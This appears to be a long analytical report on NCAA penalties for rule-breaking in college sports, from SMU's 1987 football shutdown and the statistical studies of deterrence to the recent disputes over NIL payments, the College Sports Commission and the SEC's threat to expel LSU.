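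How much of this decline did the ban cause? SMU's record before and after 1987 cannot settle the question, because the team might have declined anyway. A 2012 analysis used the synthetic control method, which the economists Alberto Abadie and Javier Gardeazabal had devised to estimate what terrorism cost the Basque economy. The method builds an imaginary version of the team that never received the ban:

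1. The researcher gathers the records of similar teams that did not receive the penalty.
2. Each team gets a weight of zero or more, and the weights add up to one. The researcher chooses them so that the weighted average of the teams' records follows SMU's as closely as possible before 1987.
3. The same weights, applied to the years after 1987, give an estimate of how SMU would have done without the penalty.
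4. The estimated effect in each year is SMU's actual record minus that weighted average.

The analysis attributed the slow recovery mainly to damage from the sanctions, including weaker recruiting, less interest from fans and less support from the university. That is plausible, but the analysis doesn't isolate the effect of the cancelled season. The same ruling also cut scholarships and limited recruiting, and at about the same time SMU raised its admission standards for athletes, which ruled out many of the players it used to recruit. The years before 1987 are also a poor baseline, because SMU owed much of its success to paying players and would probably have lost more games once it stopped, even without the sanctions.

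SMU had begun to decline before the ban. Journalists ranked it third in the country at the start of the 1985 season, but after the August penalties it won six games and lost five. It had the same record in 1986. The 1985 sanctions, or the bad publicity around them, may already have been weakening the team before the NCAA shut it down.

The shutdown did not permanently stop SMU from breaking NCAA rules. The NCAA News' *Infractions case* (2001) reported that the football team had been put back on probation for two years and had to give up its record in ten games from the 1998 season because it had used an ineligible player. In 2015 the NCAA punished the university for academic fraud in men's basketball and recruiting violations in golf (NCAA, *SMU commits men’s basketball and golf violations*). The NCAA did not shut down a team in either case.

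### Did the ban destroy the Southwest Conference?

The Southwest Conference broke up in 1996, leaving Houston, Rice and Texas Christian University (TCU) without a place in a major conference. Many accounts blame the SMU ban for the break-up. If they are right, the penalty harmed far more people than the NCAA intended.

But widespread cheating, and the punishments for it, would have weakened the conference even if SMU had kept playing. According to the NCAA (1986), TCU discovered that boosters were paying seven of its football players. The NCAA put TCU on probation for three years, having reduced the penalty because of how the university responded. When the NCAA closed SMU's team, it was also investigating Texas, Texas A&M, Texas Tech and Houston. Sports Illustrated calculated that six of the conference's nine members might soon be serving penalties at once.

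Losing SMU for two years must have hurt the conference's finances and reputation, but the departures that ended the conference also had other causes. Arkansas, which was not under investigation in 1987, left for the richer Southeastern Conference in the early 1990s. Texas, Texas A&M, Texas Tech and Baylor then joined the members of another league to form the Big 12. These schools wanted larger television audiences than a league confined to Texas could offer.

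### Morehouse and MacMurray

The NCAA's last two shutdowns were unlike the earlier ones. At Morehouse College, in Division II, a part-time soccer coach recruited two Nigerian-born players who had already played professionally. They appeared in a few games before they had enrolled. For a time the athletic department did not know that the college had a soccer team. Morehouse cancelled its 2003 season, and that November the NCAA cancelled the next two and imposed five years of probation. It was the college's first major case, but the committee saw "a complete failure" to keep the programme within the rules.

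MacMurray College, a small college in Illinois, played in Division III, where athletic scholarships are forbidden. Its part-time tennis coach, Neal Hart, and his father arranged $126,000 in grants for ten foreign players between 2000 and 2004. When the athletic director found out, he cancelled the rest of the season and reported the matter to the NCAA. This was also the college's first major case, and the team had never won more than six matches in a season under Hart. The NCAA still closed the tennis programme for two seasons, after a hearing at which Hart called some of the association's rules "a joke".

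Neither team recovered. Morehouse had already been planning to drop soccer as a varsity sport, and MacMurray's tennis team never played again before the college closed in 2020. A shutdown may well be permanent for a team that brings in no money, because the university has little reason to restart it.

Both colleges had already cancelled games before the NCAA ruled, so the shutdowns look harsh compared with how it treated larger schools with longer records. Each division has its own infractions committee, so some of the difference may be due to who sat on them. But the NCAA also seems to have found it much easier to shut down a team when few people would notice, and a tennis team at a small college has no television contract, few spectators and no opponents who depend on its visits for income.

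### The programmes that escaped

The committee came close to closing several large programmes after SMU, and it usually explained why it had held back.

Kansas won the national basketball championship in 1988. Later that year, the NCAA found that the team's coach, Larry Brown, and others had given a player considering a transfer to Kansas money for plane tickets, clothes and his grandmother's electricity bill. Kansas qualified as a repeat violator because of a football case in 1983, and Berst said it had been "on the bubble". An NCAA official said the programme escaped the death penalty because of "unique circumstances", according to McCormick in *KU escapes 'death penalty' for abuses*.

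The NCAA's *Marshall University Infractions Report* (1990) explains that in NCAA cases this phrase ordinarily covered prompt detection of violations, reporting them to the NCAA, cooperation, and strong disciplinary action before the hearing. Marshall's basketball coach had knowingly disregarded the rules in running his programme, but the university had found the violations, reported them and obtained his resignation. The committee therefore announced a two-year ban on new basketball scholarships but suspended it immediately, leaving only the smaller cuts Marshall had chosen for itself.

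The committee gave Kansas credit because only one athlete was proven to have received payments and because Brown no longer worked there. He had left to coach a professional team, which looks more like a promotion than a punishment. Even so, Kansas became the first champion the NCAA barred from defending its title.

Kentucky's basketball team risked a ban again in 1989. The NCAA had penalised the university the year before for failing to cooperate with an earlier investigation, and the committee now wrote that the violations would justify cancelling one or two seasons. It decided against a ban because the university's president, David Roselle, had "acted forcefully" to uncover the facts. He had also forced out the head coach and the athletic director.

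Alabama's football programme faced 11 major charges in 2001, one of which followed a newspaper report that a high-school coach had received $200,000 to steer a star player there. Alabama offered to give up 15 scholarships over three years but not to miss any bowl games. In 2002 the committee took away 21 scholarships, banned the team from bowls for two years and added five years of probation. Its chairman, Thomas Yeager, said the university had been "staring down the barrel of a gun".

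The clearest case for a shutdown was probably Texas Southern University in 2012, but the NCAA did not order one. It found violations in 13 sports over seven years, including academic fraud, and found that the university had lied about imposing penalties on itself. It called the university a "double repeat violator". Texas Southern had been on probation or breaking the rules in all but six years since 1992. But its president and athletic director cooperated, and the university had dismissed its football coach and forced its basketball coach to resign. The NCAA banned the football team from the postseason for two years and the basketball team for one. It also discussed a shutdown for Penn State that year but did not impose it.

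Rewarding cooperation may help the NCAA gather evidence, but it also means that the threat of a shutdown does little to discourage the original violation. A university that cheats faces no penalty if the NCAA never finds out, and if it is caught, it can dismiss the coach, open its files and expect to keep its team. The shutdown then threatens only universities that handle an investigation badly.

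SMU's case doesn't quite fit this pattern, because its cooperation probably shortened the ban from two seasons to one but didn't prevent it. Its president, athletic director and head coach had also left before the hearing. Under the standards the committee applied at Kentucky two years later, SMU might have kept its team.

### Universities that closed their own teams

Some universities have shut down their own teams, a step the NCAA was reluctant to take. The University of San Francisco had won three national basketball championships, and its team was still among the best in the country around 1980. It had also faced two NCAA cases in the late 1970s. After the second, the university's president, the Rev. John Lo Schiavo, warned that he would close the team if there was any further trouble. Boosters kept paying players. In 1982, when the team's best player admitted to taking $1,000 a month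 for a job he did not do, Lo Schiavo closed the team.

San Francisco went without a team for three seasons. It has never regained its former standing, mainly because Lo Schiavo raised admission standards for athletes. He said in 2011 that he had never questioned the decision, since "we had to make the point that we mean what we say".

Tulane University closed its men's basketball team in 1985, after prosecutors accused five players of point shaving and the head coach admitted to paying players. The president, Eamon Kelly, wanted to end the programme permanently, but it returned in 1989. The closure lasted longer than any the NCAA has imposed on a Division I team.

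A university president is in a better position to close a team than an outside committee. The president can act on evidence that might not persuade a panel, doesn't have to treat other schools the same way, and can choose when the team comes back. The president also answers for the reputation of the entire university, which a scandal in one sport can damage, while the NCAA also has to consider other members' schedules and television income. The San Francisco case suggests that even a sincere threat has limits, because the boosters were outside the president's control and had much less to lose than the university did.

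### The odds of a shutdown

*NCAA Division I Committee on Infractions* (2016), a study done for the committee by Temple University's Sport Industry Research Center, counted 554 major Division I cases between 1953 and 2014. Two of them (0.36%), Southwestern Louisiana and SMU, ended in a shutdown, while 42% brought a postseason ban and nearly 87% brought probation. The count begins just after Kentucky's shutdown in 1952.

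A university with a recent major case was at only slightly greater risk of a shutdown. Repeat offenders accounted for 12.6% of the cases, or about 70. Even if both shutdowns came from this group, fewer than 3% of them lost a season. The researchers found that repeat offenders received longer probation and longer postseason bans than other schools, but their scholarship cuts were no larger.

Between 1988 and 2014 the committee decided 278 cases without closing a team. The NCAA has not cancelled a Division I team's season since then either, even in the Michigan case of 2025. The count alone is weak evidence that the SMU case frightened the committee out of using the penalty, because shutdowns were already very rare. There were 276 cases before 1988, and two ended in shutdowns. If those two shutdowns had fallen at random among all 554 cases, the chance of both landing in the earlier group would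 have been (276 × 275) ÷ (554 × 553), or about 25%.

The reason for the gap hardly matters to a university. No shutdowns in 278 cases is statistically consistent with a risk of up to about 1% per case, and a school faces that risk only if the NCAA catches it.

Changes in the other penalties are better evidence that the committee grew more reluctant to shut programmes down. Television bans appeared in 34% of cases from 1975 to 1987, but in only 1% from 1999 to 2012. The average postseason ban fell from 1.77 years in 1965–74 to 1.24 years in 1999–2012. Over the same decades, show-cause orders against coaches and other staff went from being almost unknown to appearing in half of all cases. The Sport Industry Research Center suggested that the shorter postseason bans might reflect a move away from penalties that keep schools out of high-profile competition, of which a shutdown is the most extreme.

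John Lombardi, a former president of the University of Florida, compared the SMU ban to the atomic bombs of the Second World War. He said the results were so catastrophic that "now we'll do anything to avoid dropping another one" (Dodds, 2015). Lombardi was describing the mood among university leaders, whereas the committee cited cooperation and dismissals when it explained its decisions at Kentucky and Texas Southern. Both accounts can be true, because a committee that dreads a penalty will be quick to accept a coach's resignation as a reason not to use it.

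## Did the NCAA's penalties reduce rule-breaking?

The NCAA intends its penalties to deter schools from breaking the rules again and to take away any advantage they gained. It is hard to check whether they deter anyone, because the NCAA can count only the violations it finds:

*recorded cases = violations × chance of detection*

Suppose programmes commit 1,000 serious violations and the NCAA finds 5% of them, or 50. If programmes then commit half as many and the NCAA finds 10%, it still finds 50. The number of cases can therefore stay the same even when cheating falls or rises sharply. Harsher penalties make the number even harder to interpret, because they give programmes a reason both to obey the rules and to hide violations more carefully.

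### Cases before and after the SMU ban

The Sport Industry Research Center's count of major Division I cases covers the longest period, from 1953 to 2014. The committee cut scholarships in 46% of these cases but imposed financial penalties in only 12%, and the median fine was $25,000.

| Period | Major cases |
|---|---|
| 1975–79 | 34 |
| 1980–84 | 55 |
| 1985–89 | 69 |
| 1990–94 | 55 |
| 1995–99 | 50 |
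| 2000–04 | 50 |
| 2005–09 | 57 |
| 2010–14 | 49 |

The number of cases fell by a fifth, from 69 in the late 1980s to 55 in 1990–94, but this is weak evidence that closing SMU's football team in 1987 deterred other schools. Nearly all of the fall comes from 1986, the year before the closure, which had 23 cases. The other four years of the late 1980s averaged 11.5 cases, and 1990–94 averaged 11. Even if 1986 was not unusual, chance alone would split 124 cases between the two periods at least this unevenly about one time in four.

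The researchers dated each case by its final report, which typically came several years after the violations. Most reports from 1987 to 1989 therefore covered violations from before the SMU ban, and any deterrent effect should appear from about 1990. From then until 2014, every five-year total was between 49 and 57 cases. There was no large, lasting fall in recorded cases, although cheating could still have fallen if the NCAA was getting better at finding it.

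Many punished schools offended again. The study's 554 cases involved 215 schools, of which 138 (64%) had at least two major cases. Two schools had nine each. Most of the later cases came more than five years after the school's previous one, often enough time for the coaches and the president to have been replaced. The schools with the most cases may also have had the most to gain from cheating, or the rivals most likely to suspect them. Still, if major penalties had a lasting deterrent effect, fewer schools should have had a second case.

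### Schools began to report themselves

Schools reported the violations themselves in 9% of major cases before 1984 and in 48% since then. The total number of cases rose from 76 in the 1970s to 105 in the 1990s, but roughly applying those shares to whole decades suggests that the number uncovered by people outside the school fell from about 69 to about 55. Schools may have been hiding fewer violations, or they may have been reporting violations that the NCAA would have found anyway.

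Penalties probably encouraged some schools to report their own violations. Schools that reported themselves received shorter probation than similar schools that did not, and in football cases they also received shorter postseason bans and smaller scholarship cuts. There was no clear benefit in men's basketball cases. The penalties may therefore have influenced what schools did after a violation more than whether they committed one.

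Similarly, a law requiring AI developers to report safety incidents would probably increase the number of recorded incidents at first, even if the developers were becoming more careful.

### How many of the biggest programmes broke the rules?

Inside Higher Ed counted punished schools at the top level of college football, where the most money is at stake. The NCAA punished 57 of the 106 schools at that level in the 1980s. It found major violations at 54 schools in the 1990s, and at 53 of 120 from 2001 to 2010. The share fell from 54% in the 1980s to 44% in the 2000s, a modest improvement. An earlier Inside Higher Ed tally found that the NCAA had punished 30 of 117 top-level schools from 2000 to 2004, but that much lower share isn't directly comparable because it covers only half a decade.

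Each case counts once in these tallies, however serious it was. In 2003 the NCAA punished Michigan because a booster had given at least four basketball players more than $600,000 in cash and other benefits. In 2007 it punished Colorado for charging athletes without scholarships the wrong amount for meals.

Two former heads of the infractions committee thought the violations had become less serious. Josephine Potuto said a number of her cases involved too much practice or too many phone calls, which she considered different in kind from the pay scandals of the 1980s. Gene Marsh suggested that there might be fewer violations and more people looking for them. Both had helped run the system, so they had some reason to think well of it, but they had also read the evidence in the cases.

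Marsh was more worried about academic violations, which rose from 8 cases in the 1990s to 15 in the next decade. He partly blamed changes to the NCAA's rules, which had dropped the minimum test score for new athletes and then begun to penalise teams whose athletes fell behind in their studies. If Marsh was right, a penalty meant to improve education gave some staff a new reason to cheat.

The same tallies allow a crude test of whether harsher penalties deter more cheating. The NCAA barred teams at 31 top-level schools from the postseason in the 1990s, but at only six in the 2000s. If postseason bans had been preventing a lot of cheating, the number of schools with major cases should have risen as the bans became rare, but it hardly changed. This is only weak evidence against the bans' effectiveness, because milder offences could explain both the lighter penalties and the steady count.

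More recent counts use different categories. Duncan (2016) reported in *Enforcement Self-Study* that NCAA staff had brought, or would soon bring, 47 Division I cases in the three years after the 2013 reforms. That is about 16 a year, up from about 10 a year in 2010–14, and the committee's 30 decisions in 2024–25 look like a further rise. These figures don't show that cheating increased, because the reforms replaced the old definition of a major case, and a single case can now produce several decisions.

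Duncan, who ran the NCAA's enforcement department, wrote that the new penalties had worked as intended. But he judged his department mainly by how quickly it handled cases and how satisfied schools were with its service. A department could do well on both measures while cheating increased. The group that designed the reforms had considered regular outside audits and rejected them.

### Which schools get caught?

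Most economists regard the NCAA as a cartel, a group of competitors that agree to limit competition, in this case over pay for players. Any member can gain by secretly paying more. *Monitoring Cartel Behavior and Stability* (Humphreys and Ruseski, 2003) cites an estimate that a top college football player was worth more than $500,000 a year to his school, far more than the value of a scholarship. The NCAA could not watch every contact with thousands of recruits, and in 1988 it had only 28 enforcement staff. Schools therefore watched one another's results and reported rivals that improved suspiciously fast.

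In *Crime or Punishment?*, Fleisher, Goff and colleagues (1988) looked for signs of this indirect policing in 85 leading football programmes from 1953 to 1983. They found that the NCAA was more likely to punish schools whose winning percentage varied a lot. They argued that enforcement protected consistent winners at the expense of schools trying to catch up.

Humphreys and Ruseski used yearly data instead of averages over three decades, and reached a different result. They followed all 104 schools that played top-level football every year from 1978 to 1990. They used a probit model, a statistical method for yes-or-no outcomes, to estimate how various factors changed the probability that a school's football team was on probation for recruiting violations in a given year. Teams were on probation for such violations about 3% of the time.

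A higher winning percentage in the previous season made probation more likely, while variation in results had no clear effect. Schools with experienced head coaches and higher spending on education were less likely to be on probation. The model identified offenders fairly well. Among more than 1,200 cases, each covering one school in one year, the 100 it rated most likely to involve probation included 17 of the 41 that did. A random choice of 100 would have included about three.

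These results show more about who gets caught than about who is deterred. Winning attracts suspicion, but a team may also win because it pays its players, and the model cannot separate these explanations. *Financing Intercollegiate Athletics*, a later study by Humphreys and Ruseski covering 1978 to 2005, found that past results, empty stadium seats and coaching experience explained probation until 1993 but not afterwards. The NCAA changed its enforcement policy in 1993, and schools were also moving between conferences more often. The policy change is another reason to be careful when comparing cases from before and after the early 1990s.

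The 2003 paper also sets out when cheating stops being worthwhile. A school has no reason to cheat if

*Q × D + (1 − Q) × m ≤ P*

where *Q* is the chance of escaping detection, *D* is the payoff from undetected cheating, *m* is the payoff under the maximum penalty and *P* is the payoff from obeying the rules. Suppose obeying is worth 10 and undetected cheating is worth 14. If the maximum penalty leaves the school with nothing, the NCAA needs to catch about 29% of cheats to make cheating unprofitable. If the penalty leaves the school with 8, the NCAA needs to catch about 67%.

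Humphreys and Ruseski noted that the NCAA cartel had lasted for decades with hardly any shutdowns, and inferred that milder penalties were enough to sustain it. This seems too generous to the NCAA, because a cartel can survive a lot of cheating as long as most players still receive less than they would in an open market. The NCAA punished more than half of the top-level schools during the 1980s, and its limits on pay were still in place when the decade ended.

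### Closer tests of deterrence

Fizel and Brown (2014), in *Assessing the Determinants of NCAA Football Violations*, tried to explain why schools decide to cheat. Their data covered every major football programme from 1981 to 2011, with one observation per school per year and 3,420 in total. Their model included a school's own incentives, its rivals' behaviour and the NCAA's enforcement. Earlier studies had usually examined these factors separately, which risked attributing the effect of one to another.

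They found that each of the three mattered, as did a university's leadership and whether it was public or private. The enforcement result is the most relevant here because it shows that violations varied with the NCAA's approach. But the researchers could observe only the violations that the NCAA had established. A change in enforcement could alter that number by changing how schools behaved or just how many violations the NCAA caught.

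Walker, Soebbing and Seifried (2021) ran the most direct test in *Are the Punishments Consistent?*, using 4,589 yearly observations of Division I schools from 2003 to 2015, including 148 punished cases. They mainly studied how the NCAA chooses penalties, but as a preliminary step they estimated what made a school more likely to have a case. One factor they tested was the number of sanctions the NCAA had imposed on all schools in the previous year. They expected more sanctions to reduce misconduct but found no significant effect.

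This is a weak test, for several reasons:

- **Few separate data points.** The number of sanctions in a given year is the same for every school, so thousands of observations contain only about a dozen different values.
- **An imprecise estimate.** The margin of error is wide enough to include a large effect. At its edge, a year with 45 sanctions, the highest in the data, would be followed by less than half as many cases as a year with none.
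- **Doubtful timing.** Walker and colleagues identified misconduct from the NCAA's database of decided cases. If they dated it by the decision, most of the violations took place before the sanctions that were supposed to deter them.
- **No shutdowns.** None took place in those years, so the result applies only to milder penalties.

The kind of school did matter. Schools that played top-level football were more likely to have an infractions case, and schools without a football team were less likely. This fits the idea that money drives cheating, though the NCAA and the press may also watch the richest programmes more closely.

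Surveys avoid part of the detection problem, because people can admit to violations that the NCAA never found. Walker and colleagues describe a survey of college athletes in which many of the infractions were minor. The survey's researchers concluded that NCAA punishment did little to restrain athletes, and that informal pressure restrained them much more. But a coach or booster who pays recruits has different motives from a player who accepts a free meal, and would be much less likely to answer honestly.

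Depken and Wilson (2006), in *NCAA Enforcement and Competitive Balance in College Football*, approached the question indirectly by measuring how evenly matched teams were in 11 major football conferences from 1953 to 2003. More investigations and probations were associated with more even competition, but longer probations were associated with less. One explanation is that frequent enforcement stops some teams from buying an advantage, while long penalties leave the punished teams too weak to compete. A severe penalty could therefore make a conference less balanced even if it deterred every other school, so balance is a poor measure of deterrence.

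### What do penalties cost a university?

In *Incentives for Post-Apprehension Self-Punishment*, Winfree and McCluskey studied schools that punished themselves after the NCAA had caught them but before it ruled. They found that the self-imposed penalties significantly affected the type of punishment the NCAA finally chose. They argued that a school may be able to steer the NCAA towards the punishment that would cost the school the least revenue.

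The University of Mississippi kept its football team out of bowl games in 2017, and the NCAA later counted that season as the first year of a two-year ban. Self-imposed penalties can save time and show that a university accepts responsibility. But a university that chooses when to serve a ban can pick a season in which its team was unlikely to win much anyway.

*The Anti Flutie Effect* (Cormier, Eggers and colleagues, 2022) measured how bowl bans affected universities beyond the football team. It compared 117 universities from 1998 to 2018, allowing for lasting differences between universities and for national trends. The bans covered 15 postseasons at ten universities. At the banned universities, average donations per graduate fell by about $11, or 11%, and the share of applicants admitted rose by roughly three to four percentage points. An earlier study, *The Negative Effect of NCAA Football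 Bowl Bans on University Enrolment* (Eggers and colleagues, 2019), found that bans also reduced the number of applications.

The ban itself may not have caused all of this damage. Cormier and colleagues say donations fell after a ban, but their results table shows the fall in the year before it, when the scandal was often already public. Donors may have been reacting to the cheating rather than the punishment. Graduation rates even improved, by about two percentage points. Other research on the harm done by sanctions is mixed, and one study cited by Cormier and colleagues found that losing scholarships had no effect on applications.

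Even a penalty that costs the university a lot of money may do little to deter the people who decide whether to cheat. A drop in donations matters to a university president, but much less to a booster or to a coach who expects to have another job by the time the NCAA issues its decision.

### Did the SMU ban frighten other schools?

None of these studies isolates the effect of the SMU shutdown on other schools. Fleisher and colleagues' data end four years before the shutdown. Humphreys and Ruseski's first study covers it, but they asked which schools ended up on probation, not whether schools behaved differently after February 1987. Fizel and Brown compared whole periods of enforcement, so their results combine the effect of the shutdown with the effects of everything else that changed. Walker and colleagues' data begin 16 years after the shutdown.

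The shutdown's effect on cheating would be hard to isolate because every school heard the news at the same time, leaving no unaffected group for comparison. During the 1980s, the NCAA also introduced the repeat-violator rule, schools reported far more of their own violations, and television money grew rapidly, which made cheating more rewarding. If the shutdown did reduce cheating, the growing rewards could have hidden the effect.

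The ban plausibly discouraged the most blatant payments for a while, which would fit Potuto's impression that cases were milder. But larger compliance staffs, which catch small violations before they grow, could also explain that impression, as could the NCAA's having begun to treat smaller offences as major ones.

A better test would compare schools that had a recent major case, the only ones the repeat-violator rule threatened, with similar schools that had clean records. If the SMU ban deterred violations, they should have fallen more in the first group after 1987. However, Division I had only about 11 major cases a year, and repeat offenders accounted for about one in eight of them. The comparison would depend on one or two cases a year, too few to detect anything but a very large effect.

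## What happens when powerful universities resist punishment?

The NCAA can enforce a penalty only if the university accepts it and no court blocks it. In 1987 SMU promised not to appeal its punishment, even though it did not yet know what the punishment would be. Since then universities, and the state governments that run many of them, have become much more willing to fight penalties. The NCAA has also lost much of its power over the offence for which it closed SMU's team.

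### Penn State, 2012

In June 2012 a jury convicted Jerry Sandusky, a former assistant football coach at Pennsylvania State University (Penn State), of sexually abusing ten boys. The university had hired Louis Freeh, a former FBI director, to investigate. He concluded in July that the university's president, head football coach Joe Paterno, and two other officials had concealed what they knew about Sandusky.

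Eleven days later the NCAA's president, Mark Emmert, announced that Penn State had signed a consent decree, a settlement in which it accepted these penalties:

- a fine of $60 million, about a year's football revenue, to pay for programmes against child abuse
- a four-year ban from bowl games
- a cut in new football scholarships from 25 to 15 a year for four years
- five years of probation
- the loss of 112 wins from 1998 to 2011

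The fine was much larger than Michigan's in 2025. Lists of record NCAA fines tend to leave it out, presumably because it came from a settlement and not from the Committee on Infractions, which never heard the case. The NCAA relied on Freeh's report instead of investigating for itself. Its authority was also doubtful, because Sandusky's crimes, though far worse than paying a recruit, did not obviously break a rule about sport. The NCAA had to rely on general principles about ethical conduct and a university's control of its teams.

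Penn State's new president, Rodney Erickson, said the university signed because the alternative was a shutdown lasting several years. Edward Ray, who chaired the NCAA's executive committee, disputed this, saying its members had discussed a shutdown but most had not wanted one. Emmert suggested that the punishment would probably have been worse if Penn State had not cooperated. Erickson could not see how the committee was leaning, which helps reconcile these accounts. A threat can work on someone who believes it even if the people making it would not have carried it out.

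Emails disclosed in a lawsuit in 2014 made the NCAA's position look even weaker. In July 2012 its head of enforcement, Julie Roe, had described the approach to Penn State as "a bluff". She feared that the NCAA would eventually lose if the Committee on Infractions had to rule. She seems to have been referring to the NCAA's claim to have authority over the case, more than its talk of a shutdown. The NCAA replied that the emails showed ordinary internal debate.

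The NCAA later withdrew most of the penalties. In September 2013 it began restoring scholarships, and a year later it ended the bowl ban after two seasons. In January 2015 it agreed to replace the decree and gave back the 112 wins. Penn State still had to pay the $60 million, but all of it was to be spent in Pennsylvania. The football team never had a losing season during these years, and it won its conference in 2016.

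Summaries of the case disagree about whether lawsuits forced this retreat, but the dates suggest that they explain only part of it. Penn State never sued. Pennsylvania's governor brought an antitrust suit in January 2013, and a federal judge dismissed it that June. The NCAA then eased the scholarship cuts and the bowl ban on the advice of George Mitchell, a former US senator who was monitoring the university and reported good progress. A suit by Jake Corman, a state senator who wanted to keep the fine in Pennsylvania, was more successful. In April 2014 a state court questioned whether the decree was valid, and the 2015 agreement settled the suit shortly before trial. Corman's suit therefore probably won back the victories, and it may also have encouraged the NCAA to lift the bowl ban five months after the court's ruling.

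### States and courts against the rules on pay

The NCAA's rules on pay were more vulnerable than its rules on cheating in games, because antitrust law restricts agreements between competitors to hold down pay. In 2019 California passed a law that would stop universities from punishing athletes who earned money from endorsements, and other states followed. In June 2021 the Supreme Court ruled unanimously in *NCAA v. Alston* that the NCAA could not limit education-related benefits such as paid internships. Days later, the NCAA let athletes sell the use of their name, image and likeness (NIL), for example in advertisements.

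Boosters soon formed "collectives", groups that pool money to pay a university's athletes for such deals. The NCAA still prohibited collectives from using deals to attract recruits. When news emerged in January 2024 that the NCAA was investigating deals between a collective and athletes at the University of Tennessee, the attorneys general of Tennessee and Virginia sued the NCAA almost at once, before it had imposed a penalty.

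In February 2024, federal judge Clifton Corker ordered the NCAA to stop enforcing its ban on negotiating NIL deals with recruits while the case continued. He thought the ban probably broke antitrust law, since athletes could not learn what their NIL rights were worth without comparing offers. He also suspended the NCAA's "rule of restitution" for NIL deals, which let it punish a school for doing what a court had allowed if a higher court later reversed the decision. Schools could then rely on his order without risking that punishment.

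A week later, NCAA president Charlie Baker told members that the association would pause investigations into outside payments of this kind. That April, Virginia passed a law that let its universities pay athletes directly for NIL and barred the NCAA from punishing them for it. In 2025, the NCAA settled the Tennessee case and permanently gave up the recruiting ban. Just two years earlier, it had fined Tennessee $8 million, partly for paying recruits and their families.

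The largest change came from *House v. NCAA*, a class action. The settlement, which a judge approved in June 2025, provided about $2.8 billion for former athletes and let schools pay current ones up to an annual cap. In the first year, 307 schools paid $1.77 billion to 34,915 athletes (Pells, 2026, *Sobering details on first year of NIL payouts by athletic programs*), an average of about $50,700 each. The SMU payments that led to the shutdown totaled $61,000, shared among 13 players. Four athletes receiving the average now get more than that in a year, even after adjusting for inflation.

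Some of what SMU did would still break today's rules. A booster can't give a player cash and call it an endorsement, because an outside deal must have a genuine business purpose and a fair price. But SMU could now openly pay those players the same amount from its own budget. The NCAA used its harshest penalty to defend a ban on pay that ended less than four decades later.

### The College Sports Commission

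After the settlement, the four richest conferences (the Big Ten, the Southeastern Conference, the Big 12 and the Atlantic Coast Conference, known as the Power Four) set up the College Sports Commission to enforce its terms. According to the law firm McGuireWoods (2025), the commission polices the cap on what schools pay, oversees the approval of NIL deals and enforces limits on squad size. The NCAA kept responsibility for other offences, such as tampering and academic fraud.

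The Commission does much of its work before any offence takes place. Athletes must submit outside deals above a certain value to its clearing house, NIL Go. On3's *Big 12 becomes first Power Four conference to sign CSC participation agreement* reports that by spring 2026 NIL Go had approved more than $232 million in deals and had rejected or was still reviewing more than $100 million. An arbitrator had also upheld the system in a dispute. Blocking deals is useful, but NIL Go can block only those that athletes submit.

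Punishing schools was harder. Front Office Sports reported that the conferences agreed in principle on penalties, including a postseason ban in some cases. According to CBS Sports' *College Sports Commission sends participation agreement to Power Four conferences*, the Big Ten hesitated over such bans, and the four conferences reached agreement only after narrowing when the Commission could impose them. Meanwhile, some people in college sports had discussed paying players without submitting the deals, because the Commission had so far been unable to enforce its rules.

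The Commission tried to solve this with an 11-page participation agreement, which it sent to schools in November 2025. Schools that signed would cooperate with its investigations, accept its penalties and give up their right to sue it. They could also be liable for what their collectives did. All 68 Power Four schools had to sign before the agreement took effect, according to WTOP's *Schools receive landmark ‘University Participation Agreement’ from college sports enforcement arm* (2025), and the conferences asked them to sign by 3 December.

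The deadline passed without all the signatures. That day, Tennessee's attorney general, Jonathan Skrmetti, and his counterparts in seven other states attacked the agreement in a letter that Skrmetti's office published. Under the agreement, a school could be punished if its state's attorney general sued the Commission on its behalf, although no university controls its attorney general. The attorneys general compared this threat to the behaviour of "drug cartels and gangsters". They also objected that schools would lose access to juries and have to resolve disputes through a process that the Commission could influence. The Texas attorney general, Ken Paxton, had written to his state's universities a week earlier.

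The presidents of Arizona, Washington, Virginia Tech and Georgia publicly urged other schools to sign. The University of Arizona's *A necessary step forward for college athletics* conceded that the agreement was imperfect but argued that schools should follow rules they had made together. In January 2026 the Commission's head, Bryan Seeley, told schools that if there was a time to "stick out your neck, it's now", according to the Associated Press's *'Time to stick out your neck,' college CEO tells schools*. That spring all 16 members of the Big 12 reportedly agreed to sign, making it the first of the four conferences to do so.

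Requiring every school to sign made sense, because no school wanted to be bound by rules its rivals could ignore. But it also gave every school a veto, including those that expected to break the rules. A state government could use that veto by telling a public university not to sign. Steptoe's *Another open question in NIL enforcement* asked what the Commission could enforce against a school that had not agreed.

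The Commission's inquiries at between five and ten schools, reported in October 2026, were an early test. The schools included several contenders for the national football championship, according to CBS Sports' *Multiple Power Four programs face College Sports Commission investigations* (2026). The Commission does not appear to have penalized or cleared any of them since then. Two months is a short time for a college sports case (Michigan's took 22), so the lack of an announced outcome doesn't show that the inquiries have failed.

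### LSU and the threat of expulsion

A conference can punish a member more directly than the Commission can, by expelling it and cutting it off from the league's games and television money. In September 2026 the Southeastern Conference sued one of its founding members, Louisiana State University (LSU). It accused LSU of a "deliberate and coordinated campaign" to recruit professional athletes against league rules, according to the Associated Press' *SEC sues LSU, alleging a coordinated push to recruit ex-pro athletes* (2026).

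The dispute escalated over a former professional basketball player who had played for LSU. SEC leaders scheduled a vote for 3 December. That week LSU hired Jeffrey Kessler, an antitrust lawyer who had represented the athletes in the House case, to seek damages if the conference expelled it (CBS Sports, *LSU hires high-profile attorney to seek damages from SEC if expelled*, 2026).

The two sides settled on the day of the planned vote. LSU stayed in good standing and the conference agreed to drop its lawsuit, in return for what the conference called "meaningful measures", according to Associated Press' *SEC and LSU strike deal to avert expulsion threat* (2026). The threat of expulsion may well have won concessions that a fine would not have. Even so, after going to court and calling a vote, the conference chose to settle rather than risk the consequences of expelling a founding member.

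### A bill to protect the enforcers

The NCAA has asked Congress for protection from this kind of lawsuit. The Protect College Sports Act would prohibit schools and collectives from exceeding or evading the cap, and would give the NCAA or the Commission legal authority to enforce it, according to the Senate Commerce Committee's *PCSA Fact Sheet* (2026). It would also protect the enforcers from many antitrust suits, including suits over athletes' eligibility. The Commission would then depend much less on its unsigned contract.

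The bill would also make the cap easier to obey by raising it from $21.58 million to $48.8 million. The extra money would be for keeping current players, and supporters hope it would replace many of the outside deals that the Commission struggles to police.

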